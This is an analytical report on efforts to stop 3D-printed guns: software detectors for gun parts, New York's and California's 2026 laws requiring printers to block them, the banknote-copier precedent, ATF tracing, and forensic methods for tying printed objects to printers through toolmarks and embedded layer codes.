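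Fabbaloo's *3DPrinterOS and Montclair State University Partner to Detect 3D Printed Gun Parts* suggests a less demanding compromise, which is to label the important features of known parts and train the software on those instead of whole models. The detector could then recognise the working surfaces even if the rest of the shape was unfamiliar. This suits working parts, since their function constrains their shape, but nobody seems to have published results for it.

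General-purpose AI models might also be able to guess what a part is for. Dong and colleagues used an AI judge to decide from drawings whether a chair or card holder would do its job. A similar judge could give a human reviewer reasons for suspecting a print, which a spectrum doesn't provide. But its error rate on weapon parts is unknown, and checking a million print jobs this way would cost much more than using a 107 ms calculation. It makes more sense as a second check on files that a cheaper detector has already flagged.

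Even software that perfectly identified a part's function could not always determine whether to block the print. A licensed manufacturer may lawfully print a part that would be illegal for someone else to print, and an airsoft gun part may work mechanically like a real one.

### What the vendors claim

Several companies say they can already do this. Physna, an Ohio company that makes 3D shape search software, told the Associated Press that "geometric search is mature, it's deployed" and ready for this use, Lieb reported. Columbia's results make the claim believable for known designs. But a wrong result in a parts library search wastes a few seconds of an engineer's time, while the same mistake by a printer stops a customer from printing. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, compared the idea to a phone app that identifies trees from a photograph. Those apps are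 useful despite their mistakes because little depends on the answer.

Print&Go sells a system called 3D GUN'T, described in *Daring AM*, an article on the trade site 3DPrint.com. The company says the software checks each file against a database of firearm components, uses AI to recognise new or modified designs, and blocks matches even when the printer is offline. It can also stop a print if a camera detects a firearm being printed. The article gives no false-positive rate or recall for these features. Tom's Hardware reports that Manhattan's district attorney nevertheless cited the product when he asked the printer maker Creality to block gun parts.

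3DPrinterOS, which makes software for managing printers, announced a partnership with Montclair State University in New Jersey to develop a detector based on "unique design signatures". Fabbaloo noted that the partners said little about how it would work. All3DP, a 3D printing magazine that opposes compulsory blocking, accepts that software could probably detect gun parts but expects it to be imperfect and easy to bypass.

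No independent test of a commercial detector appears to be public. The closest is Columbia's benchmark, in which the team tested its own detectors on a private collection of weapon files. An independent laboratory could do better with a secret test set containing weapon designs that no vendor had seen, thousands of toys, props and hooks, and enough ordinary prints to measure a false-alarm rate as low as 0.01%. For each product, it should publish the share of forbidden files caught, separately for known and new designs, and the share of harmless files blocked.

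The main practical obstacle to testing is that it requires files of weapon parts, and a laboratory that shared them carelessly would be distributing weapon designs. Columbia says other groups still have no safe, properly governed way to use such files and add new ones. Each vendor therefore has to test its product on its own collection, so buyers can't compare companies' accuracy figures.

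## Requiring printers to refuse weapon parts by law

In 2026 New York and California passed laws that would ban the sale of 3D printers unless they block the printing of gun parts. Neither ban is in force, and no law of this kind has yet blocked a print. New York's ban could start in 2029 and California's probably later, and both states left themselves a way out if the technology doesn't work. Without results, any assessment has to rely on the wording of the laws, the arguments about them and the nearest precedent, which is photocopiers that won't copy banknotes.

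### What New York's law covers

New York's rules are part of a state budget law signed on 27 May 2026, according to Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* (2026). One section sets up a process for writing standards, and another bans the sale of printers that lack the required technology.

The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines a printer much more broadly than everyday usage does. The definition covers any machine that can use a digital file to make a three-dimensional object by adding material or to reshape an object by removing material. This includes computer-controlled milling machines, which can finish a metal gun frame, and probably also routers that carve wooden signs. Price and size make no difference, so the law treats a $300 desktop printer and a metal printer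 costing over $100,000 alike.

Blocking technology means hardware, software or firmware (the program built into a machine) that can stop a printer from starting any job until a detection algorithm has cleared the file. A printer that can't complete the check must therefore not print. How strict this would be in practice depends on what the state accepts as clearing a file. A detector like Columbia's, which compares files with a catalogue of known parts, clears anything that doesn't resemble one of them, including a weapon part that nobody has catalogued.

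The software has to block the printing of firearms and "illegal firearm parts". Those parts are unfinished frames and receivers, any "major component of a firearm", and any part "designed and intended" to convert a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun. A barrel is presumably a major component, but it is mostly a tube, so it is hard to distinguish from harmless parts. The rule on conversion parts is even harder to implement in software, because a file contains a part's shape but not its intended use.

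The same budget law made it a crime to use a printer to make unserialised guns, and this provision took effect on 25 August, according to the New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect August 2026* (2026). The law also made sharing gun files a misdemeanour in some circumstances. These provisions apply to people who print guns or share the files, whatever happens to the rule on printers.

### The working group and its way out

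The legislature told the state's criminal justice division, its department of state and the State University of New York to convene a working group, rather than writing a technical standard itself. The group must include experts in 3D printing, AI and digital security, firearms regulation, public safety and consumer product safety. It must recommend which types of blocking technology are suitable, how well detectors must perform and how to make the check hard to bypass.

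If the group decides that compulsory blocking is not technologically feasible, it reports this and the state does not have to write any rules. The decision suspends the mandate without repealing it, because the group can later decide that blocking has become feasible. While the bill was pending, the EFF complained that sceptical experts could "at best pause the clock".

The law doesn't define "feasible", so a working group could call blocking feasible because Columbia's detector recognises disguised copies of known parts, or infeasible because the law requires technology that ensures no firearm gets through. The law also sets no limit on how many harmless prints a detector may block, so the group will have to propose one.

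The state is also allowed, but not required, to create a library of gun files, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with printer makers, software vendors and qualified experts. Anyone with access would be forbidden to pass the files on. The library clause could be the most useful one even if the mandate never starts, because vendors now test their detectors on private collections that nobody can compare.

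### The sales ban and who is exempt

The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) forbids anyone to sell or deliver a printer in the state unless it has blocking technology. This covers online orders shipped to New York and, on a plain reading, the sale of an old printer to a neighbour. The ban doesn't require owners to change or give up the printers they already have.

The attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful sales and make the seller repay the money. A fine of $5,000 per product applies only to a "gun industry member", a term from the state's law on gun companies, so an ordinary electronics shop may never face it. Anyone harmed by a violation can also sue. That might include a person shot with a gun made on a printer without the blocking software, although the victim would have to show that the software would have prevented the shooting.

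The only exemption is for buyers who hold both a New York gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, and they must get written approval from the attorney general before the purchase. The section has no exemption for schools, hospitals, car factories or police laboratories. Most of them would never print a gun part, so a detector would have little effect on them unless it mistook other parts for gun parts and interrupted their work.

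The law gives each step a deadline:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date if each step takes all its time |
|---|---|---|
| Working group convenes | 90 days from the law's effective date | Late August to mid-September 2026 |
| Group makes recommendations | One year after convening | Late August to mid-September 2027 |
| State publishes rules | Nine months after receiving them | Late May to mid-June 2028 |
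| Sales ban begins | One year after the rules | Late May to mid-June 2029 |

The dates are ranges because the sources differ on the starting point. The ninety days after the signature ended on 25 August, but ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026) said on 10 June that the law would take effect the following week.

Either way, the first deadline has passed. Neither the state nor the press appears to have announced that the group has met or who is in it, though it may have met without an announcement. The EFF's *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* (Mir, 2026) points out that the law doesn't require the group to be open with the public.

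### California's law waits for an outside body

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Assembly Bill 2047 on 26 September 2026, in a package listed in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026). The law leaves the first move to ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards for industry. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), works like this:

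1. From 1 July 2027 at the latest, the state's Department of Justice checks every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for equipping printers with blocking technology.
2. If it has, and the standard demonstrates that blocking is technologically feasible, the department has 24 months to publish its own minimum requirements.
3. One year after that, it becomes unlawful to sell a printer in California that doesn't meet them.
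4. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department no longer has to look.

ASTM had no such standard in August 2026, according to Fabbaloo's *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026). If one appeared just before the first check and the department took all the time allowed, the ban would start in mid-2030. If it appeared just before the 2029 cut-off, the ban could start as late as mid-2032. The department may work faster and may borrow from another state's standards, but a finished New York standard would not trigger California's timetable.

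The law exempts printers used exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry, and the department can add other exceptions. Few hobbyists who make film costumes would qualify, because they probably also use their printers for other things, such as shelf brackets. California's existing gun laws list milling machines separately from 3D printers, so the ban appears to leave out milling machines, which is a substantial difference from New York's law.

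People who distribute gun files only to develop or test blocking technology are protected from California's law on sharing such files. Columbia's researchers had complained that other groups have no safe way to use weapon files, and this protection removes one of the legal risks.

### What California dropped

Earlier versions of the bill were much stricter. The table compares the final law with the June version that California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026) analysed for senators:

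| Subject | June 2026 version | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Department of Justice writes them by September 2028 | Department writes them only after ASTM has acted |
| Detector errors | Standards must set acceptable rates for false alarms and misses | Not mentioned |
| Manufacturers' attestations | Required for each model by March 2029 | Department may require them |
| Public list of approved models | Required by June 2029 | None |
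| Start of sales ban | 1 December 2029 | One year after the department's requirements |
| Penalty | Up to $25,000 per violation | None specified |
| Disabling the technology in order to make guns | A misdemeanour | No new crime |
| Industrial machines | Exempt if sold only to certain industries | Covered unless the department exempts them |

Losing the crime of circumvention may matter least. It applied only to people who intended to make firearms or help others make them unlawfully, and making a gun without a licence is already illegal in California. Losing the limits on errors matters more, because without them a printer maker could technically comply by using software that blocks thousands of harmless objects. The department can still set such limits, but is no longer required to.

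The final text also omits a June exemption for private resale of older printers. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* that existing machines will be exempt. That is true for people who keep them, but the ban covers every sale "for consideration", so someone who sells a 2025 printer second-hand could break the law once the ban begins. The department could fix this with an exception.

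Fabbaloo speculated that senators wanted credit for voting for the bill while leaving ASTM to kill it, though nothing on the record proves that. The June version already let the department adopt ASTM standards, so turning to ASTM wasn't new. But ASTM's committees include companies from the industry concerned, some of which would have to pay for blocking technology. They could delay a standard or write one that suits their own products.

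Supporters have sometimes described the law as stronger or narrower than it is. Moms Demand Action's *Leading the Way* (2026), from a volunteer network linked to Everytown, said the bill would require consumer printers to block gun printing. The final text isn't limited to consumer printers, and it requires nothing until ASTM publishes a standard.

### Other governments and the voluntary route

Washington State lawmakers proposed barring printers without blocking software before New York did, according to Fabbaloo's *New York Proposal to Regulate 3D Printers Could Disrupt Manufacturing*. The law Washington passed in 2026 instead targets gun files and gunmaking, and Colorado's law requires nothing of printer manufacturers. No national government appears to have a mandate like New York's.

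Prosecutors have also asked companies to act without a law. Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* (2026) reported in July that Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, a coalition that Manhattan's district attorney co-chairs, had written to the three printer makers. The letter, which Boulder County in Colorado publicised, asked for "commonsense safeguards" and a meeting. If a few large companies agreed, they could cover many new printers before either state's deadline. But a company could drop the check later, and its customers could buy a rival's machine.

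### Printers already sold

Neither law affects the printers that people already own. China exported close to 2 million printers to the United States in 2025. At that rate, Americans would acquire nearly 7 million more by the time New York's ban began in mid-2029, including about 400,000 in New York if sales there were proportional to population. After that, someone who wanted an unblocked printer could buy one second-hand or in a neighbouring state.

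Supporters can reply that cheap printers wear out. If a fifth of the old machines stopped working each year, about half would be left after three years and a third after five. The ban would also reach beginners sooner than experienced makers, since beginners are buying their first printer. A teenager who gets a printer in 2031 might then have one that checks its files.

That makes Manhattan district attorney Alvin Bragg's prediction of a "complete game changer", quoted by ABC7 New York, hard to believe for the first few years. An effect that grows as printers wear out would also be difficult to measure, because gun designs, policing and other laws would change over the same years.

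### Firmware that owners can replace

Many desktop printers run open-source firmware, which owners may read, alter and replace. An owner can therefore remove a check in the firmware by installing a version without it. California's June version tried to address this with two main designs. In the first, the printer examines every file it receives. In the second, the printer accepts instructions only from one approved slicer, which has already checked the design.

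The second design is easier to build because files are easiest to check in the slicer, but it ties the customer to one company's software. Mir argues that New York's law will let manufacturers "lock in users and collect their data". A company could also use the lock to stop owners from using cheaper plastic or a rival's slicer, with gun safety as the excuse.

The June version also mentioned a third option, in which open-source software would prove to the printer that a check had been done. Such proof usually requires a secret key, and a program that anyone can rebuild from published code can't store one securely. Somebody would have to approve each version, which would remove much of the freedom that makes open-source software useful.

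In *3D Printer Surveillance*, security expert Schneier (2026) compares laws requiring printers to block weapon parts with digital rights management, the software locks that publishers put on films and music. He sympathises with the goal but thinks the laws fail, as digital rights management does, because both try to stop a general-purpose machine from doing one specific thing.

The comparison with copy protection on films is fair for determined people, but it overstates the problem in one respect. Once one person has broken the lock on a film, everyone else can watch an ordinary copy. Each printer owner has to modify their own machine, and some will not bother or know how. However, one person with a modified printer can make guns for many others, as the dealers in American police cases have done.

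### Harmless and lawful objects

A stricter detector blocks more objects unrelated to guns. *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (Lieb, 2026) quotes Mir's examples of a pipe and an S-shaped wall hanger that might resemble a conversion part. Accuracy tests so far show that false alarms could be rare for a short list of known parts, but common if the software has to recognise anything that looks like a weapon.

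The best reply to concerns about blocking harmless parts is that a standard could start with a short list of weapon parts and let customers appeal refusals. New York's group is free to propose this. Neither law guarantees an appeal, so a workshop whose hook the software refused to print would depend on the printer company to fix the error.

Some people may also lawfully print the forbidden parts, but a federally licensed manufacturer without a New York gunsmith licence would not qualify for New York's exemption. In the law review post *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, Farrar expects manufacturers to include blocking in all markets instead of making separate models for New York and California. If they do, a more awkward problem could arise, because a printer could refuse a job in a state where that job is legal. Manufacturers could switch the check off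 for customers in those states, but anyone who wanted an unblocked printer would then have an easy way to get one.

Gun-rights groups object to the restriction itself. The National Rifle Association told Lieb that such measures restrict only responsible, law-abiding Americans. The California Rifle & Pistol Association argued that the June bill raised serious Second Amendment problems. The Senate committee responded in its analysis that the bill regulated the sale of machines, not guns, and that the Supreme Court has cast little doubt on conditions on commercial sales. The committee was less sure about the First Amendment, because forcing a company to include certain software might count as compelled speech. It called a limiting device on machines with many other uses "a new step". No court appears to have ruled on either mandate.

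### Who would see the files

Neither law requires printers to be online and send their files to an outside service, though Fabbaloo says California's system would. The definitions allow a check that runs on the printer or, like Columbia's detector, on an ordinary computer.

The privacy objection is still a good one, because neither law forbids the outside service. An engineering company that prints an unreleased product has reason to worry about copies of its designs on someone else's server, where an employee or a hacker might find them. Printer manufacturers could well choose a cloud service, because it would be easier for them to update and harder for users to study and defeat. The standard would have to require files to stay on the customer's machine, or at least require the service to delete them after the check.

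Farrar also describes a worry that the list of forbidden shapes will grow once a checking system is in place. Companies might ask to add spare parts or popular characters, and a government might want to block protest symbols. Both laws cover only guns and gun parts, and expanding them would take another vote. But a private company running its own checks could expand its list without a vote, and the owners of valuable designs would have a strong reason to ask it to.

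### The cost to small makers

A detector costs about the same to develop whether a company sells a thousand printers a year or a million. If developing, testing and updating one cost a hypothetical $500,000 a year, the larger company would spend 50 cents per printer and the smaller one $500, which could be more than the printer's price. Almost any fixed cost would similarly add more per printer for the smaller company.

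Fabbaloo expects some brands to leave New York and small companies to pay a larger company to check files, perhaps with a fee for each print. The EFF warned that established manufacturers could profit from shutting out new competitors. Bragg's account gives that warning some support, since he quoted manufacturers as willing to put blocking technology in their machines. ABC7 New York also reported that the state wrote the law in partnership with manufacturers. Their willingness also suggests that large companies think some form of blocking is possible.

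Adafruit, which makes open-source electronics, proposed alternatives, according to 3D Printing Industry. The company suggested exempting open-source firmware, protecting sellers who act in good faith, replacing scanning with warnings at the point of sale, and having independent experts assess feasibility first. New York's working group could make that assessment if its members are independent. An exemption for open-source firmware would protect hobbyists and small makers, but it would also cover the machines whose owners can most easily remove a check.

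A free detector would be a better way to reduce the cost. If the state paid for one and kept it up to date, small makers would still have to fit it into their printers, but they would not have to collect weapon files or train software. Columbia has already published its benchmark code, though not the weapon designs.

### Would an imperfect block do any good?

The Association of 3D Printing supports both states' legislation, yet its executive chairman, Bill Decker, told Lieb that "it's not going to work" and called it "more of a political statement". Decker expects criminals to change their designs or print elsewhere. Lieb doesn't say why the association supports the legislation anyway. A trade body may reasonably prefer one negotiated standard to several hostile ones, or may not want to appear to oppose gun control.

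Everytown, which sponsored California's bill, says the technology to block weapon parts already exists and that police are finding more printed guns. Its *New York Shuts Down the Plastic Pipeline* reports that New York police recovered nearly 600 ghost guns in 2022, only four of them printed, and that by 2024 printed guns made up nearly a quarter of the total. These figures show that the problem is growing, but not that a block would reduce it.

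The argument for these laws that best fits the evidence is that they make printing weapon parts take more effort. Farrar notes that laws have often changed behaviour by removing the easy choice, and that supporters are betting that most people will give up when a printer refuses. Recoveries of kit guns fell after regulation and lawsuits made the kits harder to buy, which gives this argument some support. But the state could sue the companies that sold kits, whereas a person with a printer can keep trying at home.

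In the chain from intent to harm, blocking would lower f, the chance that someone with a design gets a usable print. If half of printers have the check three years after the ban, and it stops half of the people who try to make a gun part on one of them, it would stop a quarter of attempts. Some of those people would borrow another printer or buy a gun, so harm would fall by less. Both figures are guesses, and a working group could improve on them by giving volunteers printers with the check and a harmless forbidden shape, such as the shelf bracket, and counting how many manage to print it.

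Some of Everytown's examples suggest that people who already print guns would be the hardest to stop. In the committee's analysis, it describes a San Jose teenager who had two printers in his bedroom and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns. Making that many guns takes more work than finding a printer that doesn't block them. The stronger argument for the law is that it could stop people who have not yet made a gun.

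### Copiers that refuse banknotes

Critics say other tools aren't expected to block misuse. Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* observes that table saws don't scan wood for weapon shapes. Colour copiers are the best counterexample, because these general-purpose machines have refused to copy banknotes for decades.

Many banknotes carry a repeated pattern of five small rings, each about a millimetre across. The spacing between the rings is always in the same proportion to their size. A copier that detects this arrangement while scanning a page will not make a normal copy. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, identified the pattern in 2002 and named it the EURion constellation because it resembles the stars of Orion and he found it on euro notes.

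Image software uses a separate system. A group of central banks supplies a detection module to software and equipment companies, which include it voluntarily. Adobe included it in Photoshop CS, released in October 2003, which blocked users from opening pictures of banknotes. The group keeps secret how the module works. Some colour printers also mark each page with nearly invisible dots, which help investigators trace a copy but don't prevent copying.

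Nobody appears to have published a reliable measurement of how much counterfeiting these systems prevent. Central banks introduced holograms, raised printing and new inks over the same years, so a fall in fake notes could have several causes. Counterfeiters still use ordinary scanners and inkjet printers. The precedent shows that manufacturers can build a refusal into millions of machines with little public complaint, but it is weak evidence that the refusal stops crime.

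Banknotes are far easier to recognise than gun files, which have no equivalent of the ring pattern printed on notes. Almost nothing else that people copy contains that pattern. There are also few note designs, and they change slowly, while people post new gun designs all the time.

Gun-part makers also have more freedom to vary their work than banknote forgers. A fake banknote has to look like a particular real one, so any change that hides it from a machine risks making it less convincing to a shopkeeper. A gun part only has to work, so its maker can change any surface that doesn't affect how it fits or fires.

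A fairly small number of companies made most colour copiers, with closed software that customers rarely touched, whereas desktop 3D printers come from many makers. Some owners choose a desktop printer because they can change its software.

Conversion devices are the weapon parts most like banknotes, because their shape can vary less. If a mandate covered only these devices at first, a detector would need only a short catalogue and would encounter relatively few harmless lookalikes. Printed conversion devices also probably outnumber printed guns in American police records. New York's working group could recommend starting with them, since the law leaves the group to propose the performance standards.

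## Tracing a printed object to its printer and maker

Police usually trace a gun by its serial number, which a home-made gun rarely has. Researchers have tried reading the accidental marks that every printer leaves, and making printers add a code to what they print. Both methods work in laboratories, but neither has replaced the serial number in ordinary police work.

### What a serial number leads to

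An American gun trace follows sales records. Police send ATF the make, model and serial number, and ATF works from the manufacturer through the wholesaler and the shop to the last known retail buyer. If the shop has closed, ATF searches the records the shop had to hand over. ATF used such records to complete 46% of the requests it received in 2022 and 2023, according to its *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*. It identified a buyer for 79.8% of the crime guns traced for 2023.

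Gun traces fail mostly for clerical reasons. ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024) covers 1.9 million guns from 2017 to 2021. In 7.2% of cases, police had supplied incomplete or invalid details, and in 5.0% the dealer's record was missing. Another 3.4% of the guns were too old to trace, and 2.5% had a damaged or partial serial number.

A successful trace often doesn't identify the person police are looking for. In 2022 and 2023, the buyer was also the person found with the gun in 12.8% of successful traces. The two were different people in 55.8%, and police knew of no possessor in the rest. The median gun traced in 2023 had been sold 2.9 years earlier, which left time for it to change hands. A trace is therefore usually a lead, and it is most useful when police trace several crime guns to the same buyer.

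The system also depends on dealers keeping old sales records. *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*, a law firm's note, describes a proposal to let dealers discard them after 20 or 30 years instead of keeping them indefinitely. This would probably affect few traces of pistols, since police recovered 56% of traced pistols within three years of sale, but it would affect more traces of old revolvers and shotguns.

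### Where the trace stops

An unserialised weapon usually has no record to look up. ATF still asks police to submit these guns, but the trace usually records only that one was found. USAFacts' *Ghost guns sent to the ATF have more than tripled since 2019* reports that ATF identified the original purchaser of about 1% of the 37,980 privately made firearms submitted from 2017 to 2021, compared with 77% of crime guns overall.

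USAFacts does not explain how 1% of the traces succeeded. Dealers may have added numbers to some of the guns, and officers may have mislabelled some factory guns as home-made. Good Morning America reported that the Supreme Court, in its 2025 decision on gun kits, repeated the government's view that efforts to trace such guns had "proven almost entirely futile".

Home-made guns have become a large share of the crime guns that ATF cannot trace to a buyer. If ATF's totals include them, as seems likely, they were about 9% of these untraced guns in 2017–2021, and about 26% in 2023 if the 1% success rate still held. Some home-made guns carry counterfeit or copied markings, which can be worse than none because, according to ATF, they can send investigators after the wrong person.

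Police do find makers without tracing the gun itself. In a Wisconsin case described by ATF, investigators already suspected that a man with a felony conviction was making and selling guns. In his basement they found several 3D printers, printed frames and memory cards holding the designs. In Ohio, a suspect admitted after a search that he had sold at least six receivers and four finished guns. ATF identified how the guns were reaching buyers in 299 of 316 trafficking investigations that involved privately made firearms. But ATF already had enough information to open an investigation in these cases, so they don't show how often police can start from an unmarked gun and find its maker.

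### Making home builders add a number

One answer is to require serial numbers on home-made guns. Federal law does not require them on guns people make for themselves, but ATF's *Definition of "Frame or Receiver" and Identification of Firearms* (2022) requires licensed dealers to mark and record an unmarked gun when they take it into stock. The gun can be traced from that point on, and removing its number becomes a federal offence, as it is for a factory gun.

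In its comments on the draft rule, the gun industry's trade body predicted that many owners would refuse to take a home-made gun to a shop that had to mark it, and that unsafe guns would go unrepaired (NSSF, 2021). The final rule partly addressed this by letting dealers do same-day repairs without marking the gun, provided they return it to the person who brought it in. This removes the safety objection, but it also leaves many owners with no reason to get a serial number.

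Several states go further. By 2022, according to the notes to ATF's rule, California banned owning a gun without a serial number or other identification from the state. Connecticut banned making one without attaching a state-issued number, and Hawaii barred unlicensed people from making or possessing printed guns without a number. Rhode Island banned printed guns altogether.

The limited evidence suggests that compliance is low. Californians applied for 7,784 serial numbers between 2018 and 2023, enough to cover fewer than 4% of the kits that one company sold into the state over roughly the same years. The true rate among finished guns could be somewhat higher, because some buyers moved away or never built their kits. No other state appears to have published a comparable count.

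Even with low compliance, the rule lets police charge the owner of an unmarked gun without knowing who made it. But it does little for tracing, because the people who apply are willing to give their names to the state and are probably the least likely to sell guns to criminals.

### Accidental marks from the printer

A toolmark is a trace that a particular machine leaves on what it makes. Examiners have long compared the scratches on a bullet with those from a suspect's gun. *Source Printer Classification using Printer Specific Local Texture Descriptor* (2018) applies a similar idea to the texture of pages from office printers.

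Two 3D printers of the same model leave different flaws in the objects they print because their parts differ slightly. A desktop plastic printer typically moves its nozzle and feeds its plastic with four stepper motors, which turn in small fixed steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Information Embedding in Forensic 3D Fingerprinting*, put the usual error in those steps at up to about 5%. Belts also stretch by different amounts, nozzles wear, and one machine's temperature sensor may read slightly higher than another's. The resulting flaws recur because the same parts cause them in each print, and they can be inside the object as well as on its surface. *A Preliminary Study for Identification of Additive Manufactured Objects with Transmitted Images* (2020) describes shining near-infrared light through products that looked alike and telling them apart by differences in internal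 structure and small manufacturing errors.

To train a classifier, researchers print many objects on each of several machines, photograph or scan the surfaces, and label each picture with the machine that made it. A neural network learns which patterns go with which machine, and the researchers test it on objects it was not trained on. The objects need to vary in plastic, colour and settings, because if each machine used only one spool, the network might learn to recognise the spool rather than the machine.

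PrinTracker, a system that a team led from the University at Buffalo published in 2018, identified printers from scans of printed door keys. It matched keys to the right one of 14 printers 99.8% of the time, and the result held when the team repeated the test ten months later. In 2025, a University of Illinois team led by William King published a larger study using photographs of 9,192 parts from 21 machines and four printing processes. The team identified the source machine with 98% accuracy from about one square millimetre of surface. Some of the machines were the same model running the same settings and material, which makes their parts harder to tell apart.

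Unlike a toolmark, which identifies a machine, the shape of a gun usually identifies only its design. Everytown reproduces social media posts in which designers recognise their own frames in police photographs. Police can learn from this which file the maker used, but many people may have the same file. One popular site claims more than 15,000 downloads for a single pistol design.

### One machine among millions

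Both studies tested whether a classifier could identify which of a known set of machines had made an object, and the right machine was always in the set. A classifier tested this way picks the closest match even if the real source is absent. An investigator tracing a gun of unknown origin needs one that can also report that no machine in the set made it.

The number of candidate printers matters just as much. Suppose the software wrongly matches a gun to 1% of the printers that did not make it. If detectives have seized one printer from each of 20 suspects, and one of those printers made the gun, they should expect about 0.2 false matches, so a match would be strong evidence. The United States probably has more than three million printers, and a search of three million would produce about 30,000 false matches. Even a false-match rate of one in 100,000 would produce 30.

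Existing studies are far too small to establish such a rate. Twenty-one machines make 210 different pairs, so a test with no false matches would show only that the rate is probably below about 1.4%, by the rule of three used earlier for gun detectors. Ruling out a rate above one in three million would take about nine million pairs, which means comparing about 4,200 printers with one another. Even these figures are optimistic, because pairs that share a machine are not independent, and some pairs, such as a plastic-powder machine and a resin one, are easy to tell apart.

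Police also have no reference prints from people's machines, and collecting them would be a huge and intrusive task. Toolmarks do work on the millions of printers already sold, but they are most useful where investigators already have a suspect's printer, as they did in Wisconsin, and want to know whether it made a gun found somewhere else. The main weakness of this comparison is that a printer's marks change as parts wear and its owner replaces them. The ten-month result is encouraging, but a detective may find the printer years after the gun.

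No published court ruling appears to have accepted or rejected an identification of a 3D printer from its toolmarks. Federal judges and many state judges ask whether a method has been tested, whether its error rate is known and whether other specialists accept it. Printer toolmark identification has been tested reasonably well, but no study gives an error rate for the question a jury would face, which is whether a particular printer made the object when any other printer might have.

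In 2023 Maryland's highest court ruled that a firearms examiner should not have told a jury, without qualification, that bullets came from a particular gun. Matching objects to printers is a newer practice than matching bullets to guns and has had much less testing in real cases, so for now it is better suited to directing an investigation than to proving guilt. An examiner who testifies about a printer should give the error rate, the number of machines compared and how the conclusion would change if another printer of the same model were involved.

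### Codes built into the layers

A mark embedded in the object can contain the printer's number, which avoids having to pick one machine from millions. Researchers have tried surface bumps, hidden cavities, radio tags and changes in printing speed or layer thickness. Wang and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis worked on a harder case, in which someone has broken the object and hidden some of the pieces.

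Their code stores bits in the thickness of the printed layers. In the more readable version, a 0 is a thin layer followed by one twice as thick, and a 1 is a single layer three times as thick as the thin one. Each bit therefore takes up the same height, which was 0.24 mm on their plastic printer. In a less visible version, every bit is two layers whose thicknesses are either equal or slightly different. A program reads the code from a series of microscope pictures taken along the object's side. The team suggests that a CT scanner could read the layers if the surface were too damaged for the microscope, but did not test one.

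Very few bits are enough to identify a printer. Twenty-four bits can number 16.8 million machines, and another 24 can record the minute of printing over a 30-year period. Protecting the message against breakage takes many more bits, however, and they all have to fit along the height of the print. The table gives the height needed for messages of the two lengths that the team printed:

| Message | Breaks the code is sure to survive, if no pieces are missing | Bits printed | Height in melted plastic | Height in resin |
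|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 bits | 1 | 133 | 32 mm | 16 mm |
| 39 bits | 3 | 249 | 60 mm | 30 mm |
| 120 bits | 1 | 281 | 67 mm | 34 mm |
| 120 bits | 3 | 425 | 102 mm | 51 mm |

A pistol frame has room for a long code, but conversion devices are much smaller, and many would be too short for even the 39-bit message in melted plastic. These devices may be more common than frames in American police records of printed weapon parts, so a marking rule designed around frames could miss much of the problem. A shorter message or thinner layers would help, but thinner layers are harder to print accurately and to read.

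### How much of the object has to survive

Wang and colleagues divide the message into short, distinct blocks, each starting with a pattern that cannot appear by accident inside another block. A reader can then recognise any complete block on a fragment. The code also carries extra information that lets software work out the order of the blocks.

The guarantee is

4t + 2s/B ≤ 4α

where t is the number of breaks, s is the number of lost bits, B is the number of bits in a block and α is the strength of the code. In effect, a break costs four points, a lost block costs two, and a code of strength 3 has 12 points to spend. It can survive three breaks with nothing missing, or two breaks and two lost blocks.

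Most real breaks cost less than this. A crack that runs diagonally across the layers leaves some of the same layers on both pieces, so software can line the pieces up again. Only breaks that run along a layer, or nearly so, count in full. This explains why the results in simulation are much better than the guarantee. The team broke a digital pistol frame carrying a 128-bit message into pieces, removed some at random and tried to read the rest. The table shows how often it could:

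| Pieces | Share missing | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 97.05% | 100% |
| 20 | 75% | 48.36% | 95.95% |
| 100 | 50% | 96.75% | 100% |
| 100 | 75% | 33.59% | 100% |

The stronger code did better with 100 pieces than with 20, probably because many small surviving pieces are more likely to include some from every height. It also fits more bits into the frame, at 0.215 mm each instead of 0.342 mm, so it needs a more precise printer.

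These results come from simulations in which breakage is random and every surviving layer is readable. In physical tests, the team printed small blocks on one plastic printer and one resin printer, broke them by hand up to the guaranteed limit and recovered the message every time. That limit was three breaks, far short of 100 pieces. But police usually recover a whole gun, so whether a code survives breakage may matter less than whether the printer added one.

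### Keeping the code in the printer

A code that the slicer adds is only as reliable as the slicer, which the owner controls. Wang and colleagues therefore moved the slicing into a protected part of the printer's own processor, which other software on the machine cannot read or change. The owner sends the printer a 3D model and never handles the G-code. Slicing the model a little at a time kept memory use low. The protection added about a tenth of a second to a pistol frame that took nearly 15 hours to print, and it made no noticeable difference to the surface. Varying the layer thickness did leave the surface slightly rougher than that of an ordinary print.

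The system would burden the owner more than those figures show. Such a printer would have to refuse G-code from other slicers, which raises the same objections about lock-in and open-source firmware as compulsory blocking does. Wang and colleagues also assume that the printer's control electronics are intact, and they exclude printers that people build themselves. The system would not affect printers already sold. A missing code would therefore prove nothing about a gun, and most printed guns would not carry a code for many years.

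A code could also point to the wrong person if someone copied another printer's number. The team addresses this by including a summary of the printer's physical flaws, so that an examiner can check whether the object's toolmarks match the printer identified by the number. This is a sensible use of toolmarks because the examiner compares the object with one claimed machine instead of millions. The check still depends on the toolmarks staying stable for as long as the printer is in use.

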